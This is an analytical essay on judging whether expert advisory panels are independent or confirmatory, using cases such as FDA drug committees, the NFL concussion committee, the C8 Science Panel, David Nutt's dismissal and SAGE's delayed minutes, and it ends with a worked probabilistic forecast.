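An expert who does research for every company in a field has little reason to favour one of them, but someone who advises a single company has got to know its staff and perhaps helped to plan its trials. The company may also have chosen advisers who already liked its drug. In that case the payment did not change their minds, but it is still a good sign of how they will vote.

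A few such members can matter when a committee is evenly divided. Suppose 13 members vote independently, and ten are as likely to vote yes as no. If the other three have ordinary ties and a 60% chance of voting yes, the chance of a majority for the drug is 57%. If those three instead advise the sponsor and have an 85% chance of voting yes, the chance of a majority is 73%. But many votes are not close. Of the 76 product votes that Lurie and colleagues analysed, 34 were unanimous.

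Members with conflicts of interest have swung some close votes. In 2005 the FDA consulted its advisers on three painkillers of a type that could damage the heart. Members who had taken consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes a review of three cancer immunotherapies in which one of six results would have been different without conflicted members' votes.

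More recent studies have found less evidence that conflicts of interest affect votes. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug*, found no association between conflicts and how members voted, across 476 votes on drugs for digestive diseases. That sample is too small to rule out an effect as large as Pham-Kanter's, but they cite two other studies with similar results, including one of all FDA committees from 2008 to 2014. In 2007 Congress limited how often the FDA could let members with conflicts take part. Khan and colleagues found no ties to sponsors on their committee from 2006 onwards, so the later studies may have found no effect because the strongest ties had mostly gone.

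### Four panels that industry paid for

A company with a tie to one panel member has limited influence, since it doesn't choose the other members or write the report. When industry pays for a whole panel, it may choose the members and write the report.

| Panel | Who chose the members | Who paid | Who could publish | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food additive panels | The manufacturer or its consultants | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Safe, in every notice a company sent to FDA |
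| National Football League (NFL) committee on brain injury | The league | The league | The committee, in a medical journal | No lasting harm from repeated concussions |
| Health Effects Institute | A board independent of the sponsors | EPA and vehicle makers | The institute | Fine particles linked to deaths |
| C8 Science Panel | Both sides of a lawsuit | DuPont | The panel | Probable link to six diseases, none to the others it studied |

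Since 1958, US law has required manufacturers to get FDA's approval for food additives, but it exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* explains that Congress had in mind things like salt and vinegar. The exemption grew far beyond those because companies could decide for themselves which substances qualified. An estimated 4,646 substances had this status in 2011, according to a chart in an *Erratum* (2013) from the journal Environmental Health Perspectives. FDA had determined that 944 were safe, an expert panel run by the flavour industry's trade association had cleared 2,702, and individual manufacturers had cleared the other 1,000.

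In 2013, Neltner and colleagues examined 451 notices that companies had voluntarily sent to FDA. The manufacturer's own employees made 22% of the safety assessments, employees of a consulting firm it had hired made 13%, and panels picked by the manufacturer or a consulting firm made 64%. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels. Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini reported in *Out of balance* (2023) that conflicts of interest persisted.

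We can't learn from the notices how often such panels object, because a company whose panel objects can drop the substance or try other experts without announcing anything.

The NFL set up its brain injury committee in 1994, chose its members and paid for it. Many members worked for the league's teams. The chair, Elliot Pellman, was a rheumatologist and the New York Jets' team doctor. From 2003 the committee published a series of papers in the journal Neurosurgery, concluding that players were not suffering lasting brain damage from repeated concussions. In 2005 three members asked the journal to retract the first report of a degenerative brain disease, chronic traumatic encephalopathy, in a former NFL player. After a congressional hearing in 2009 the committee's leaders resigned, and the league accepted that concussions could cause long-term problems.

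The committee published in a peer-reviewed journal, but peer review did little to correct its work. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the data left out more than 100 concussions that team doctors had diagnosed. The league replied that it had never required teams to report every concussion. Reviewers checking an analysis can't easily detect injuries that the funder's own employees never reported.

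EPA and the vehicle makers set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study the effects of vehicle emissions, and have shared the cost about equally. The institute's board, which has no members from the sponsors, appoints one committee to choose studies and another to review the results. Harvard's Six Cities study had found death rates 26% higher in the dirtiest of six cities than in the cleanest, and EPA had used it to justify its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups attacked the study in the late 1990s, and Harvard asked the institute to arrange a reanalysis. The new team used the original data and reported nearly the same result in 2000.

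That was bad news for the vehicle makers and good news for EPA, which was also funding the institute. But in 2003 the institute published corrected versions of several other pollution studies, after researchers discovered that a setting in their statistical software had exaggerated the effects. In the largest American study, the estimated effect on deaths fell by a third to a half. The institute has therefore published results unwelcome to each of its sponsors.

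DuPont's plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, had contaminated local drinking water with C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, and residents sued in 2001. The two sides settled by agreeing on three epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, who would decide whether C8 was more likely than not linked to particular diseases among the residents. DuPont paid for the research. The panel studied more than 50 conditions and by 2012 had found a probable link to six, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and high cholesterol. It found no probable link to heart disease, stroke or adult-onset diabetes.

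Both sides had agreed to be bound by the answer. If the panel found a link, DuPont could no longer dispute that C8 can cause the disease. If it found none, the residents could not bring claims over that disease, the West Virginia Record reported. DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, later paid $671 million to settle the remaining claims.

### Is it the money or the control?

DuPont paid for the C8 research and the NFL paid for its committee's work, so funding alone can't explain why the C8 panel reached conclusions that were costly to its funder and the NFL committee didn't. The NFL picked its own employees and associates, while DuPont could appoint only people the residents' lawyers would also accept.

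Four panels are a poor sample, though, since people remember the NFL committee largely because it was wrong. *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (Barnes and Bero, 1996) offers a cleaner comparison, using projects funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies created in 1988. Outside scientists reviewed and chose some of the projects, while tobacco executives awarded others directly. The same companies paid for both. The executives' projects were more likely to deal with second-hand smoke, to support the industry's position, and to be used by the industry to argue against restrictions on smoking in public places.

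This is good evidence that control over selection matters when the funder stays the same, although the two sets of projects also differed in subject. Barnes and Bero also suggest that the projects chosen by scientists served the companies by lending them credibility and drawing attention to other indoor pollutants. Outside selection may protect a study's findings without protecting the choice of what to study, so a forecaster should still look at the charter of a panel whose members seem independent.

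A funder that never interferes can still influence a panel, because it may decide not to renew one whose report it disliked, and members who want the work to continue will know that. Joint funding and paying the whole cost in advance both help, because no single sponsor can then quietly end the panel. A panel that depends on one company for funding each year, as many of those set up by AI companies do, has neither protection. Government panels can face similar pressure through their budgets and secretariats.

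Another explanation for the difference is that companies give up control of appointments only when they have to. DuPont faced a lawsuit, and the vehicle makers faced regulation by the agency that paid the other half of the bill. In both cases a verdict from a panel the company had picked would have been useless, because the opponent would not have accepted it. This fits Letterie and Swank's model of choosing an adviser to win over sceptics. Nobody could make the NFL share the appointments in 1994, or make food manufacturers share theirs. So joint selection is a good sign, but a company with no strong opponent may have little reason to adopt it.

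Joint selection has drawbacks. Each side will probably reject anyone who has publicly favoured the other, which may exclude some of the most knowledgeable people. The C8 panel also took about seven years to finish, partly because it had to carry out new studies. A government that needs advice by the summer can't copy that arrangement, but it could still let its critics name or veto some members.

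### Should panels exclude everyone with industry ties?

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published a version of the Nejstgaard review. Its summary, Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, suggests that doctors and patients should mainly use guidelines written by people with no financial conflicts. The obvious objection to applying this to panels comes from the Searle Civil Justice Institute, which set up a task force on FDA's committees. It points out that the qualifications that make people attractive as committee members often led to their financial ties. Strict rules could therefore leave a committee with less knowledge of the drug under review.

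Excluding a conflicted expert may have made an FDA committee more likely to endorse a bad drug in 2005. The committee was reviewing muraglitazar, a diabetes drug suspected of harming the heart. The committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest, and partly for that reason no cardiologist took part. The committee backed the drug. About a month later, outside researchers led by a cardiologist published an analysis of the same trials showing that it roughly doubled the combined risk of death, heart attack and stroke, and the manufacturer eventually abandoned it. The FDA could have avoided the problem by finding another cardiologist.

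Conveners can often find replacements for advisers with conflicts of interest. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 drug committees they studied had kept the rate of declared conflicts to 20% or less. For a rare disease, though, there may be only a few qualified people, most of whom have worked on the same company's trials. A convener can then let them present evidence and answer questions without giving them a vote. Stade (2009), in *Twisted Advice*, a report for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, recommended this for any adviser who serves despite a known conflict. These experts could still persuade the voting members, but the members would at least know about their ties to the company.

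Pham-Kanter's results also suggest that a rule against all ties is too broad. Excluding people who advise only the sponsor would remove the strongest effect she found, and panels would lose much less expertise than if they excluded everyone who has ever taken a research grant from a drug company.

Excluding people with financial ties also leaves other interests in place. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, in which panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening. With so few guidelines, the confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 4.77, so this could be chance. But radiologists earn part of their living from screening and have spent their careers on it, and a declaration of company payments would not show that. Patient representatives can also have less visible ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in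 *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that FDA has paid less attention to members whose advocacy groups take money from drug companies than to conflicts among its scientists.

FDA now excludes some conflicted members and lets others take part. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers held between 2018 and 2025. The 496 invitations to members resulted in 15 recusals and one waiver, which let a member who owned shares in two competing firms take part. In April 2025 FDA said it would remove industry representatives from committees wherever the law allowed. Those representatives had no vote on the opioid committees, so removing them affects what members hear more than it affects the vote count.

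FDA must publish each waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, with the type and size of the interest and the reason for allowing it. A forecaster can therefore check whether the member has ties to the sponsor alone or also to its competitors, which Pham-Kanter's results suggest is the important distinction. But FDA does not publish its decisions to let someone take part despite a relationship that might make them look partial. It made 123 such decisions across all its committees between the 2018 and 2024 fiscal years. In 2019 it also withdrew its public explanation of how it judges financial conflicts, and it had not published a replacement by March 2026.

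## Can members disagree in public, and who controls the report?

A panel's rules matter most when a member objects to the draft or the convener dislikes the result. A dissent rule determines whether and how members may record and publish their disagreement. Publication control is the power to decide whether, when and in what wording the advice becomes public. Conveners usually settle both at the start, so an outsider can often look them up before the panel reports.

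### Six rules and the ways round them

Panels reach their conclusions by voting or by consensus. Readers can tell from a vote count how many members objected, as when the US vaccine committee split 8 to 3 on hepatitis B. Under consensus, members negotiate a text that nobody refuses to sign, which can give a stubborn minority more influence over the wording than it would have in a vote. But the negotiation tends to remove the disputed sentences, so readers may never learn that anyone objected.

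Five other rules determine what a member who loses the argument can do next.

| Rule | Where to find it before the report | How a convener can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus or voting | Charter, rules of procedure, early minutes | Press for a consensus text and never call a vote |
| Signed minority statements | Charter or code of practice; the panel's earlier reports | Give members two days to write one, or mention the objection without names |
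| Freedom to speak to the press | Code of practice, recruitment pack | Require members to warn the minister first |
| Confidentiality agreements | Public notices, if the convener issues them; otherwise, ask a member | Label ordinary papers confidential |
| Protection from removal | Statute, charter or letter of appointment | Let the member's term run out, or replace the whole panel |
| Duty to publish | Charter, or an agreement between panel and convener | Publish after the decision, or use a vague exception |

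British science committees have most of these rules in writing. The Government Office for Science's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) requires the chair to make sure that the minutes accurately reflect any significant disagreement the members cannot resolve. But the minutes generally don't record who held which view, so a reader may learn that some members disagreed but not whether they were the ones who knew most about the point.

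Written rules can also be more reassuring than actual practice. The Cabinet Office checked the websites of UK advisory bodies in late 2016 and found that just under half had no easily accessible minutes (*Functional Review of Bodies Providing Expert Advice to Government*, 2017). It is therefore better to judge a convener by what it published from its earlier panels than by its code of practice.

For *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* (2018), Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen interviewed 35 senior WHO staff in 2016 and compared their answers with the organisation's own guidance to produce a list of good practices. Under these practices, a committee should agree how it will make decisions, including what to do if consensus fails, before it drafts any recommendations. It should record diverging views and the reasons for them, and nobody should change its text without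 the members' consent.

These principles are sensible, but the interviewees were the staff who run the committees, and the study did not test whether committees that follow the principles give better advice. One interviewee said that WHO sometimes convened a committee for "political cover" rather than because it needed technical input. Another said that when experts reached a view WHO was not ready to support, it published the report with a note that the opinions were the experts' own. Such a note lets a convener publish a panel's rejection of its view without having to answer it, though this is much better than shelving the report.

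### The dismissal of David Nutt

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 requires Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs to advise ministers. The Act puts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for A. Progressive Britain's *Tripping over Nutt* (2009) quotes a member, Les King, who said that the government had used the council as "a rubber stamp, a poodle". The article credits David Nutt, who became its chair, with changing that. But the council had already gone against ministers in 2008, before Nutt took over, by advising them to keep cannabis in class C. Ministers moved it up to class B, and in 2009 they also rejected the council's advice to move ecstasy down from class A.

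Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary, later pointed out that the Home Office had accepted 20 of the council's 21 recommendations on cannabis and 11 of the 13 on ecstasy. That is 91% of the total, but ministers had rejected the two that mattered most in public. An acceptance rate can be high even when the convener has rejected the panel's main finding.

In February 2009, while ministers were preparing their response on ecstasy, Nutt published an article comparing the drug's risks with those of horse riding. Johnson's predecessor, Jacqui Smith, reprimanded him. On 29 October the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a research charity, published Nutt's ranking of drugs by harm. *Estimating drug harms* placed alcohol fifth, tobacco ninth, cannabis 11th and ecstasy 18th.

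Johnson dismissed him the next day. The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson* reports that Johnson justified this to the House of Commons by saying that Nutt's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy" and that Nutt had started a debate in the national media without warning the department. Johnson also complained that Nutt had accused Smith of distorting scientific research. The opposition's home affairs spokesman agreed with the dismissal. *Report of the 2010 NDPB Review of the Advisory Council* (Omand, 2010) records that seven other members also left the council. Nutt set up a rival, the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs.

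Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009) defended the decision on the grounds of what Nutt had agreed to when he became chair. This is reasonable, since a chair speaks for the whole panel, and a minister may doubt the next report if its chair is campaigning against the last decision. But Nutt was mostly repeating a view of the evidence that the council had already published, and Johnson did not accuse him of getting the evidence wrong. Whatever Johnson intended, the other members could see that they might lose their seats for repeating rejected advice in public.

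The case also exposed a gap in the 1971 Act, which guaranteed that there would be a council but left appointments to the Home Secretary. Similarly, Bush's bioethics council remained in place after Elizabeth Blackburn was removed from it. An observer should check whether a statute protects the members as well as the panel.

### What the new principles protect

Within a week, 28 scientists, some of them chairs of other committees, had endorsed a set of principles they wanted the government to sign (Times Higher Education's *Scientific advisers demand fresh start with Government*). The government's own draft left out two of the main protections, immunity from dismissal for proper academic activity and the freedom to repeat rejected advice in public (Times Higher Education's *Principled stand*). The draft also called on the government and its advisers to "work together to reach a shared position",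 which is hard to reconcile with an adviser's job of providing a second opinion.

The final version, the UK Government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), omits that sentence. Under these principles, advisers may communicate their advice publicly, subject to normal confidentiality, even when it seems to conflict with government policy. The advisory body decides when to publish, after discussing the timing with the government. Ministers should not reject advice before it is published, and the government should publicly acknowledge any confidentiality agreement it asks advisers to sign.

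The final version of the principles kept a clause that neither side should "act to undermine mutual trust". Corbyn (2010), in *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists*, reports that 40 eminent scientists had warned that the clause would expose advisers to "arbitrary sanction", while the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called the principles a good framework. The science minister, Lord Drayson, told MPs that a minister would have to identify a clear breach of trust before dismissing anyone (Times Higher Education). The principles contain neither this requirement nor a procedure for dismissal. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government 2009* (2009) had asked for a rule on dismissal, because Nutt's removal set a precedent for ministers to dismiss advisers summarily.

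In November 2011 the drugs council and the Home Secretary agreed more detailed terms in the Home Office's *Working Protocol*. The council publishes its advice when it presents it to ministers, so they can no longer withhold a report. Exceptions cover matters such as national security and crime prevention, and the protocol states that this list is not exhaustive. The chair must raise any substantive drugs policy issue with ministers before speaking about it publicly, unless the council is already due to publish on it. Nutt's briefing would probably have broken that rule.

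Members serve three-year terms, which ministers can renew twice. A member who hopes to serve the full nine years therefore needs a minister's approval two more times, and a minister who wants to remove a critic can let the critic's term expire.

The Government Office for Science's 2021 code is stricter about the press than the 2010 principles. Members who give interviews in a personal capacity must not comment on the committee's operations or outputs, which is hard to reconcile with a freedom to communicate their advice. Most members will probably follow the stricter rule to be safe, so a forecast should assume they do. An outsider can easily find the code and the protocol before a report appears, since the UK Government's recruitment pack for the drugs council lists both.

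### SAGE and the missing minutes

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises the UK government during crises. It first met about Covid on 22 January 2020. Ministers said for months that they were following the science, but the government published neither SAGE's minutes nor the names of its participants. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs that the minutes would come out once SAGE stopped meeting about the emergency. In late April the Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended some of its meetings. The government released a list of participants on 4 May and the first large batch of minutes on 29 May, more than two months after the first lockdown began.

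The delay made it harder for outsiders to check SAGE's reasoning. According to the minutes for 13 March, SAGE agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter that weekend calling for tougher measures, but they could not see this conclusion or the argument for it. The government ordered a lockdown ten days after the meeting. The public could not read the minutes until 11 weeks after the meeting.

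Officials eventually began to publish minutes regularly, but sometimes still published them late. On 21 September SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of measures to consider introducing immediately, including a short lockdown that became known as a circuit breaker. The government chose milder restrictions. It published the minutes of the SAGE meeting on 12 October, hours after Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had announced a new system of local restrictions. The leader of the opposition called for a circuit breaker the next day, and England went into a second lockdown on 5 November.

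SAGE was not just confirming its convener's view in September, because it had proposed something its convener didn't want to do. Ministers knew this three weeks before the public did. Such a delay is possible when a duty to publish has no deadline. The 2021 code is a modest improvement. Committees should normally approve minutes at their next meeting and publish them as soon as possible afterwards, though those that meet infrequently have up to three months. Three months is a long time in an epidemic, and even the minutes of 13 March would have met that limit.

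David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded to SAGE's secrecy by founding Independent SAGE, which streamed its first meeting online on 4 May 2020. It published its members' names from the start and took questions from journalists. Some members also sat on SAGE's subgroups. It gave the public another scientific view while they could not read SAGE's advice.

Independent SAGE was less useful as a check on whether SAGE was right. Unlike the air pollution experts whom EPA had dismissed, its members did not begin with the official group's papers. King had convened the group because he was dissatisfied with the official process, and by the summer it was campaigning for the country to eliminate the virus. Critics said it was no longer giving neutral advice. Its support for a stricter policy was predictable, so that support was weak evidence that the policy was right.

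### The case for private discussion

Some confidentiality probably improves advice. People find it harder to abandon a position they have defended on the record, and a scientist may keep a half-formed idea to herself if she expects to see it in the newspaper. A WHO official interviewed by Gopinathan and colleagues made this point about members who would otherwise be afraid to suggest anything new. The members of the President's Commission who changed their minds about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment might have found that harder if they had felt obliged to defend a public position.

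In 1993 the members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings would eventually be made public. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. Members of an advisory panel have less to lose than central bankers, but they may also want to avoid looking foolish or disloyal in a transcript.

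However, the argument for private discussion doesn't justify hiding members' names or final positions. Members can argue in private for six months and then each say publicly whether they support the report. During the 2009 flu pandemic, WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, and its director-general said this was to protect them from commercial and other influences. Outsiders therefore could not check for conflicts of interest themselves. A later review found no evidence of commercial influence, but recommended disclosing members and their relevant interests when WHO proposes to appoint them. The Energy Department's Climate Working Group was more secretive still, because the public did not know it existed.

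A second objection is that encouraging dissent turns advisers into advocates. A member who knows that a minority statement will make headlines has less reason to look for common ground, and one who represents an interest group may dissent mainly to please it. Readers may also give a lone dissenter as much weight as the other 14 members together. These are good reasons not to expect dissent from every panel or reward members for it, but weaker reasons to forbid it, because a panel that gives its vote count and reasons lets readers see how isolated the dissenter was.

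### Why silence is hard to interpret

Readers can't tell from a report without dissent why nobody dissented. Everyone may have agreed from the start, or the evidence may have persuaded the doubters. The convener may also have appointed nobody likely to object, or the objectors may have settled for softer wording or thought they would lose their seats if they dissented.

Suppose ten members judge a plan independently, and each has a 5% chance of objecting if the plan is sound and a 25% chance if it is unsound. Most of the panel will usually back the plan either way, so nearly all the evidence is in the number of objectors. If a reader initially thinks the plan is 50% likely to be sound, how much a report with no dissents should change that estimate depends heavily on the panel's rules on dissent.

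| What objectors do | No dissents if the plan is sound | No dissents if it is unsound | Belief that the plan is sound after no dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All publish a dissent | 60% | 6% | 91% |
| One in five publishes a dissent | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| None can publish | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Real members influence each other, so unanimity is weaker evidence than the first row suggests, but the ranking should hold. A convener who presents a unanimous report as ten separate endorsements is asking readers to assume the first row applies, and they should check the rules before accepting that.

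A forecaster can compare a panel's record with how often similar panels disagree when they have to vote. More than half of the FDA product votes that Lurie and colleagues analysed were not unanimous. If a panel on a disputed subject has published ten reports without a dissent, either its members are unusually alike or its rules keep disagreements out of the reports. By contrast, Bush's bioethics council, whose chair did not push for consensus, published its split on cloning. The chair's attitude to consensus may therefore matter as much as the written rule, and it is often clear from interviews or from the reports of other panels the chair has led.

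Members can also dissent by resigning, and the convener can't edit a resignation. But resignations are a crude signal of disagreement, because members who resign give up their influence, and many who disagree will stay.

### Making the convener reply

Even if members dissent freely and publish on time, the convener can still ignore them. A duty to reply requires the convener to say publicly which advice it rejects and why. Omand thought ministers could sometimes legitimately disagree with the drugs council without disputing the science, for instance because they cared more about abstinence than about reducing harm. When ministers give reasons, outsiders can tell whether they have different priorities or refuse to accept the evidence.

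The drugs council's protocol sets out one of the more detailed versions of this duty. Ministers inclined to reject advice must first discuss it with the chair. If they reject a key recommendation, they must write to the council with their reasons before the Home Office comments publicly. They also aim to publish a response within three months, though they may take longer if they tell the council why.

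In 2017 the Cabinet Office found that other British bodies had very different arrangements, and some had no way of finding out why the government had not followed their advice. The Industrial Development Advisory Board can formally tell Parliament when a minister asks for its advice and doesn't take it. An observer can find such powers in a statute or a published protocol before a panel reports.

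A duty to reply does little good if the advice is secret. In September 2020 ministers did not have to explain publicly why they had rejected a circuit breaker, because hardly anyone outside government knew that SAGE had suggested one. The duty therefore works best alongside a fixed publication date.

A duty to reply also makes it harder for the convener to reject advice, which gives the convener a stronger motive to choose members who are unlikely to object. The drugs council's chair or another member sits on the panel that recommends new members, but the Home Secretary makes the final decision and also has to explain any rejection of the council's advice.

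## How well can the signs be combined into a forecast?

Any one sign can mislead. The panel that approved fetal tissue research, for example, was chaired by an opponent of abortion. A forecaster therefore has to weigh several signs together, and it is fairer to ask the same questions of every panel and write down the answers before the report appears.

### Eight questions

The forecaster first needs to know what the convener already thinks. Speeches, draft rules and budget requests usually show this. If the convener has no position yet, the panel has little to confirm. The table below lists the questions with the strongest evidence first, and a yes to any of them is a warning sign.

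| Question | Where to look | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would members gain from the answer the convener wants, through money or through their profession? | Conflict declarations, waivers, CVs | Statistics, on drug committee votes and medical guidelines |
| 2. Did the convener alone pick the members? | Calls for nominations, appointment notices | Statistics, mostly on who gets appointed; cases |
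| 3. Have most members already backed the convener's position in public? | Articles, testimony, petitions | Cases, some with different members answering the same question |
| 4. Has the convener just dismissed members or skipped its usual procedure? | Press releases, earlier rosters | Cases: lead, fine particles, vaccines |
| 5. Does the charter rule out the answer the convener would least like? | Charter, or the announcement if there is none | A few cases; mostly reasoning |
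| 6. Do the convener's own staff write the draft? | Charter, staff lists | Interviews in Norway; mostly reasoning |
| 7. Do the rules stop members from publishing a dissent, or let the convener remove them at will? | Codes of practice, statutes | Reasoning alone |
| 8. Can the convener delay or withhold the report? | Charter, publication agreements | Reasoning alone |

The cases behind the last two questions, such as David Nutt's dismissal and the late release of SAGE's minutes, show what the public got to hear, but they don't show that a different rule would have changed the members' conclusions.

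The order reflects how much we know about each sign, not necessarily how much it matters. Company ties have the best statistics, but on average they are associated with only a modest rise in favourable reports. Question 3 is probably the most useful in practice because it comes closest to asking the members how they will vote, although the evidence for it is only a handful of cases. A charter that rules out the unwelcome answer would outweigh every other sign, but few charters are that explicit.

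### Has anyone made such forecasts?

Nobody appears to have published a study that forecast panels' recommendations from features like these and then checked the forecasts. One reason may be that conveners choose members in many different ways. In a report on the committee that advises on US dietary guidelines, the National Academies cited this variety as an obstacle to evaluating selection methods systematically. A researcher would also have to find out what each convener thought beforehand, which official records seldom state.

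The closest research comes from medicine. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, reviewed 22 studies that compared members within a group and 30 that compared whole groups. Practitioners who performed a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than other practitioners did, and people whose work would be measured against performance criteria were more critical of them. Apart from members' specialties, Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence about which characteristics mattered.

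Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, reached a similar view when advising WHO. They found no studies of how membership affects recommendations on public health or health systems, which are closer to the subjects of most government panels. They also cite an earlier review which concluded that the choice of particular individuals had "some, but not a great deal, of influence on outcome". That conclusion is a reason for caution about question 3, though choosing one surgeon over another is a much weaker intervention than choosing only surgeons who have already endorsed the operation.

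A real association may add little to a forecast, as a small example shows. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines* (Norris, Burda and colleagues, 2012) examined 12 guidelines on breast screening for women in their forties. Eight recommended routine screening, and five of those eight had a radiologist among their authors. None of the other four did. A rule that predicts a recommendation for screening when the panel includes a radiologist, and against it otherwise, gets nine of the 12 right. Predicting "for" every time gets eight. The rule also has an advantage because it was fitted to guidelines whose recommendations were already known.

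High approval rates make it harder to tell whether the signs improve a forecast. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, studied 49 meetings and found that the majority favoured approval at 43 of them, or 88%. Anyone who always predicted approval would have been right 88% of the time. The odds of voting against approval were more than twice as high for members who were neither doctors nor biostatisticians as for doctors, and experienced members were slightly more likely to vote against. Votes were most strongly associated with the doubts members expressed during the meeting about whether the device was both safe and effective, which a forecaster can't know in advance.

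In 2013 an international group drew up the Guideline Panel Review, a checklist of seven warning signs, or red flags, that include "committee stacking". Spithoff, Leece and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers of the opioid crisis*, applied it to 13 guidelines on prescribing opioids for chronic pain and found 43 flags, an average of 3.3 each. The guideline that scored highest for overall quality in an earlier review had five. Spithoff and colleagues compared the flags with those quality scores, but not with how freely the guidelines recommended opioids, and they note that nobody has validated the checklist.

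They had the most trouble with committee stacking, because they could not easily find out what each member had thought before the guideline was written. They settled for checking whether at least 10% of members had expertise in pain and at least 10% in addiction. It therefore helps to look up members' views when the convener announces the panel, while their earlier statements are easy to separate from anything they later say to defend the report.

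### How common are confirmatory panels?

A forecast has to start from some idea of how common confirmatory panels are, and the best evidence on that is old. In 1998 GAO reported on a survey of a random sample of 900 members of US federal committees, which received 607 usable replies. About 90% of respondents agreed that their committee was fairly balanced in its points of view. About 92% said that, as far as they knew, no official had ever asked the committee for advice that went against its members' general consensus, while 4% said an official had.

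Many of those members sat on panels that review grant applications, where the agency seldom has a position to defend. GAO reported some answers separately for members of all the other committees. Of these members, 77% said no official had ever asked them for advice based on inadequate data or analysis, 13% said an official had, and 10% didn't know.

The 13% is not an estimate of how many panels are confirmatory. Some of the requests may have been innocent, for example if an official needed a quick opinion before better data arrived. But there are several reasons to think that members' answers understate the problem.

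The main difficulty is that a convener who has chosen like-minded members never needs to ask them for anything improper. The five members of the Energy Department's Climate Working Group said that no official had edited their report, and they were apparently right. People who share an outlook may also sincerely regard their panel as balanced, because no member disagrees with the others. The people best placed to notice a missing viewpoint are those the convener passed over, and GAO surveyed only committee members. It had wanted to survey members of the public who had dealt with committees, but had no list to sample from.

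The agencies supplied the members' names, a third of the sample did not send a usable reply, and GAO did not test whether the answers were true. The gap between disclosed and actual conflicts of interest can be large. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines, many of them from Danish medical societies, and found that 53% of the guideline authors had conflicts, though only one guideline included a conflict statement.

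The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an outside critic, was gloomier. It wrote that many committees still had members with significant financial conflicts and that others lacked balance. But CSPI is an advocacy group, and "many" could cover a wide range of rates. The share of confirmatory panels is unknown and probably differs a great deal between committees on historic trails and committees on vaccines.

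### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that a new panel is confirmatory, which gives odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Each sign multiplies the odds by its frequency among confirmatory panels divided by its frequency among independent ones. If 60% of confirmatory panels and 20% of independent ones have a loaded charter, seeing one triples the odds.

| Sign | Confirmatory panels with it | Independent panels with it | Multiply odds by | Chance the panel is confirmatory |
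|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 30% |
| Closed selection | 80% | 40% | 2 | 46% |
| Loaded charter | 60% | 20% | 3 | 72% |
| Convener's own secretariat | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 79% |
| Right to publish dissent | 30% | 75% | 0.4 | 61% |

Every number in the table, including the 30%, is invented, and no study supplies real ones. The method is still useful because the forecaster has to state how much each sign should count, including the reassuring ones.

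The 61% determines how much weight the panel's endorsement deserves. If the panel has a 61% chance of being Panel B, the confirmatory panel, and a 39% chance of being Panel A, the independent one, it would endorse 93.5% of sound positions (0.61 × 99% plus 0.39 × 85%) and 64.7% of unsound ones (0.61 × 90% plus 0.39 × 25%). The ratio of the two, 1.45, is the likelihood ratio, so an endorsement raises a reader's confidence that the position is sound from 50% to about 59%. Without the signs, an endorsement would have raised it to 67%.

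The calculation wrongly treats the signs as independent. A convener who wants a particular answer will probably control the selection, the charter and the staff together, so each extra sign adds less evidence than the calculation assumes. In Norway, for example, the finance ministry's commissions stood out on both selection and staffing. If closed selection and the secretariat added no information beyond the charter, the chance would be 34%, not 61%.

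The starting probability matters as much. The same four signs give a forecast of 35% if we start from 13%, the share in GAO's survey, and 78% if we start from 50%.

The reader's belief in the convener's position depends much less on these choices. Over the whole range from 34% to 78%, an endorsement raises that belief from 50% to between 56% and 66%. A rough forecast is therefore enough for deciding how far to trust the report, but accusing the convener of packing the panel requires a much better one.

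### False alarms and misses

If 30 of 100 new panels are confirmatory, and the questions flag 70% of those and 20% of the independent ones, the forecaster will flag 21 confirmatory panels and 14 independent ones. Two in five flags will be false, and nine confirmatory panels will be missed. A false alarm leads the public to ignore a sound report and gives good experts a reason to refuse the next invitation. It is therefore better to publish the probability that a panel is confirmatory than to sort panels into good and bad.

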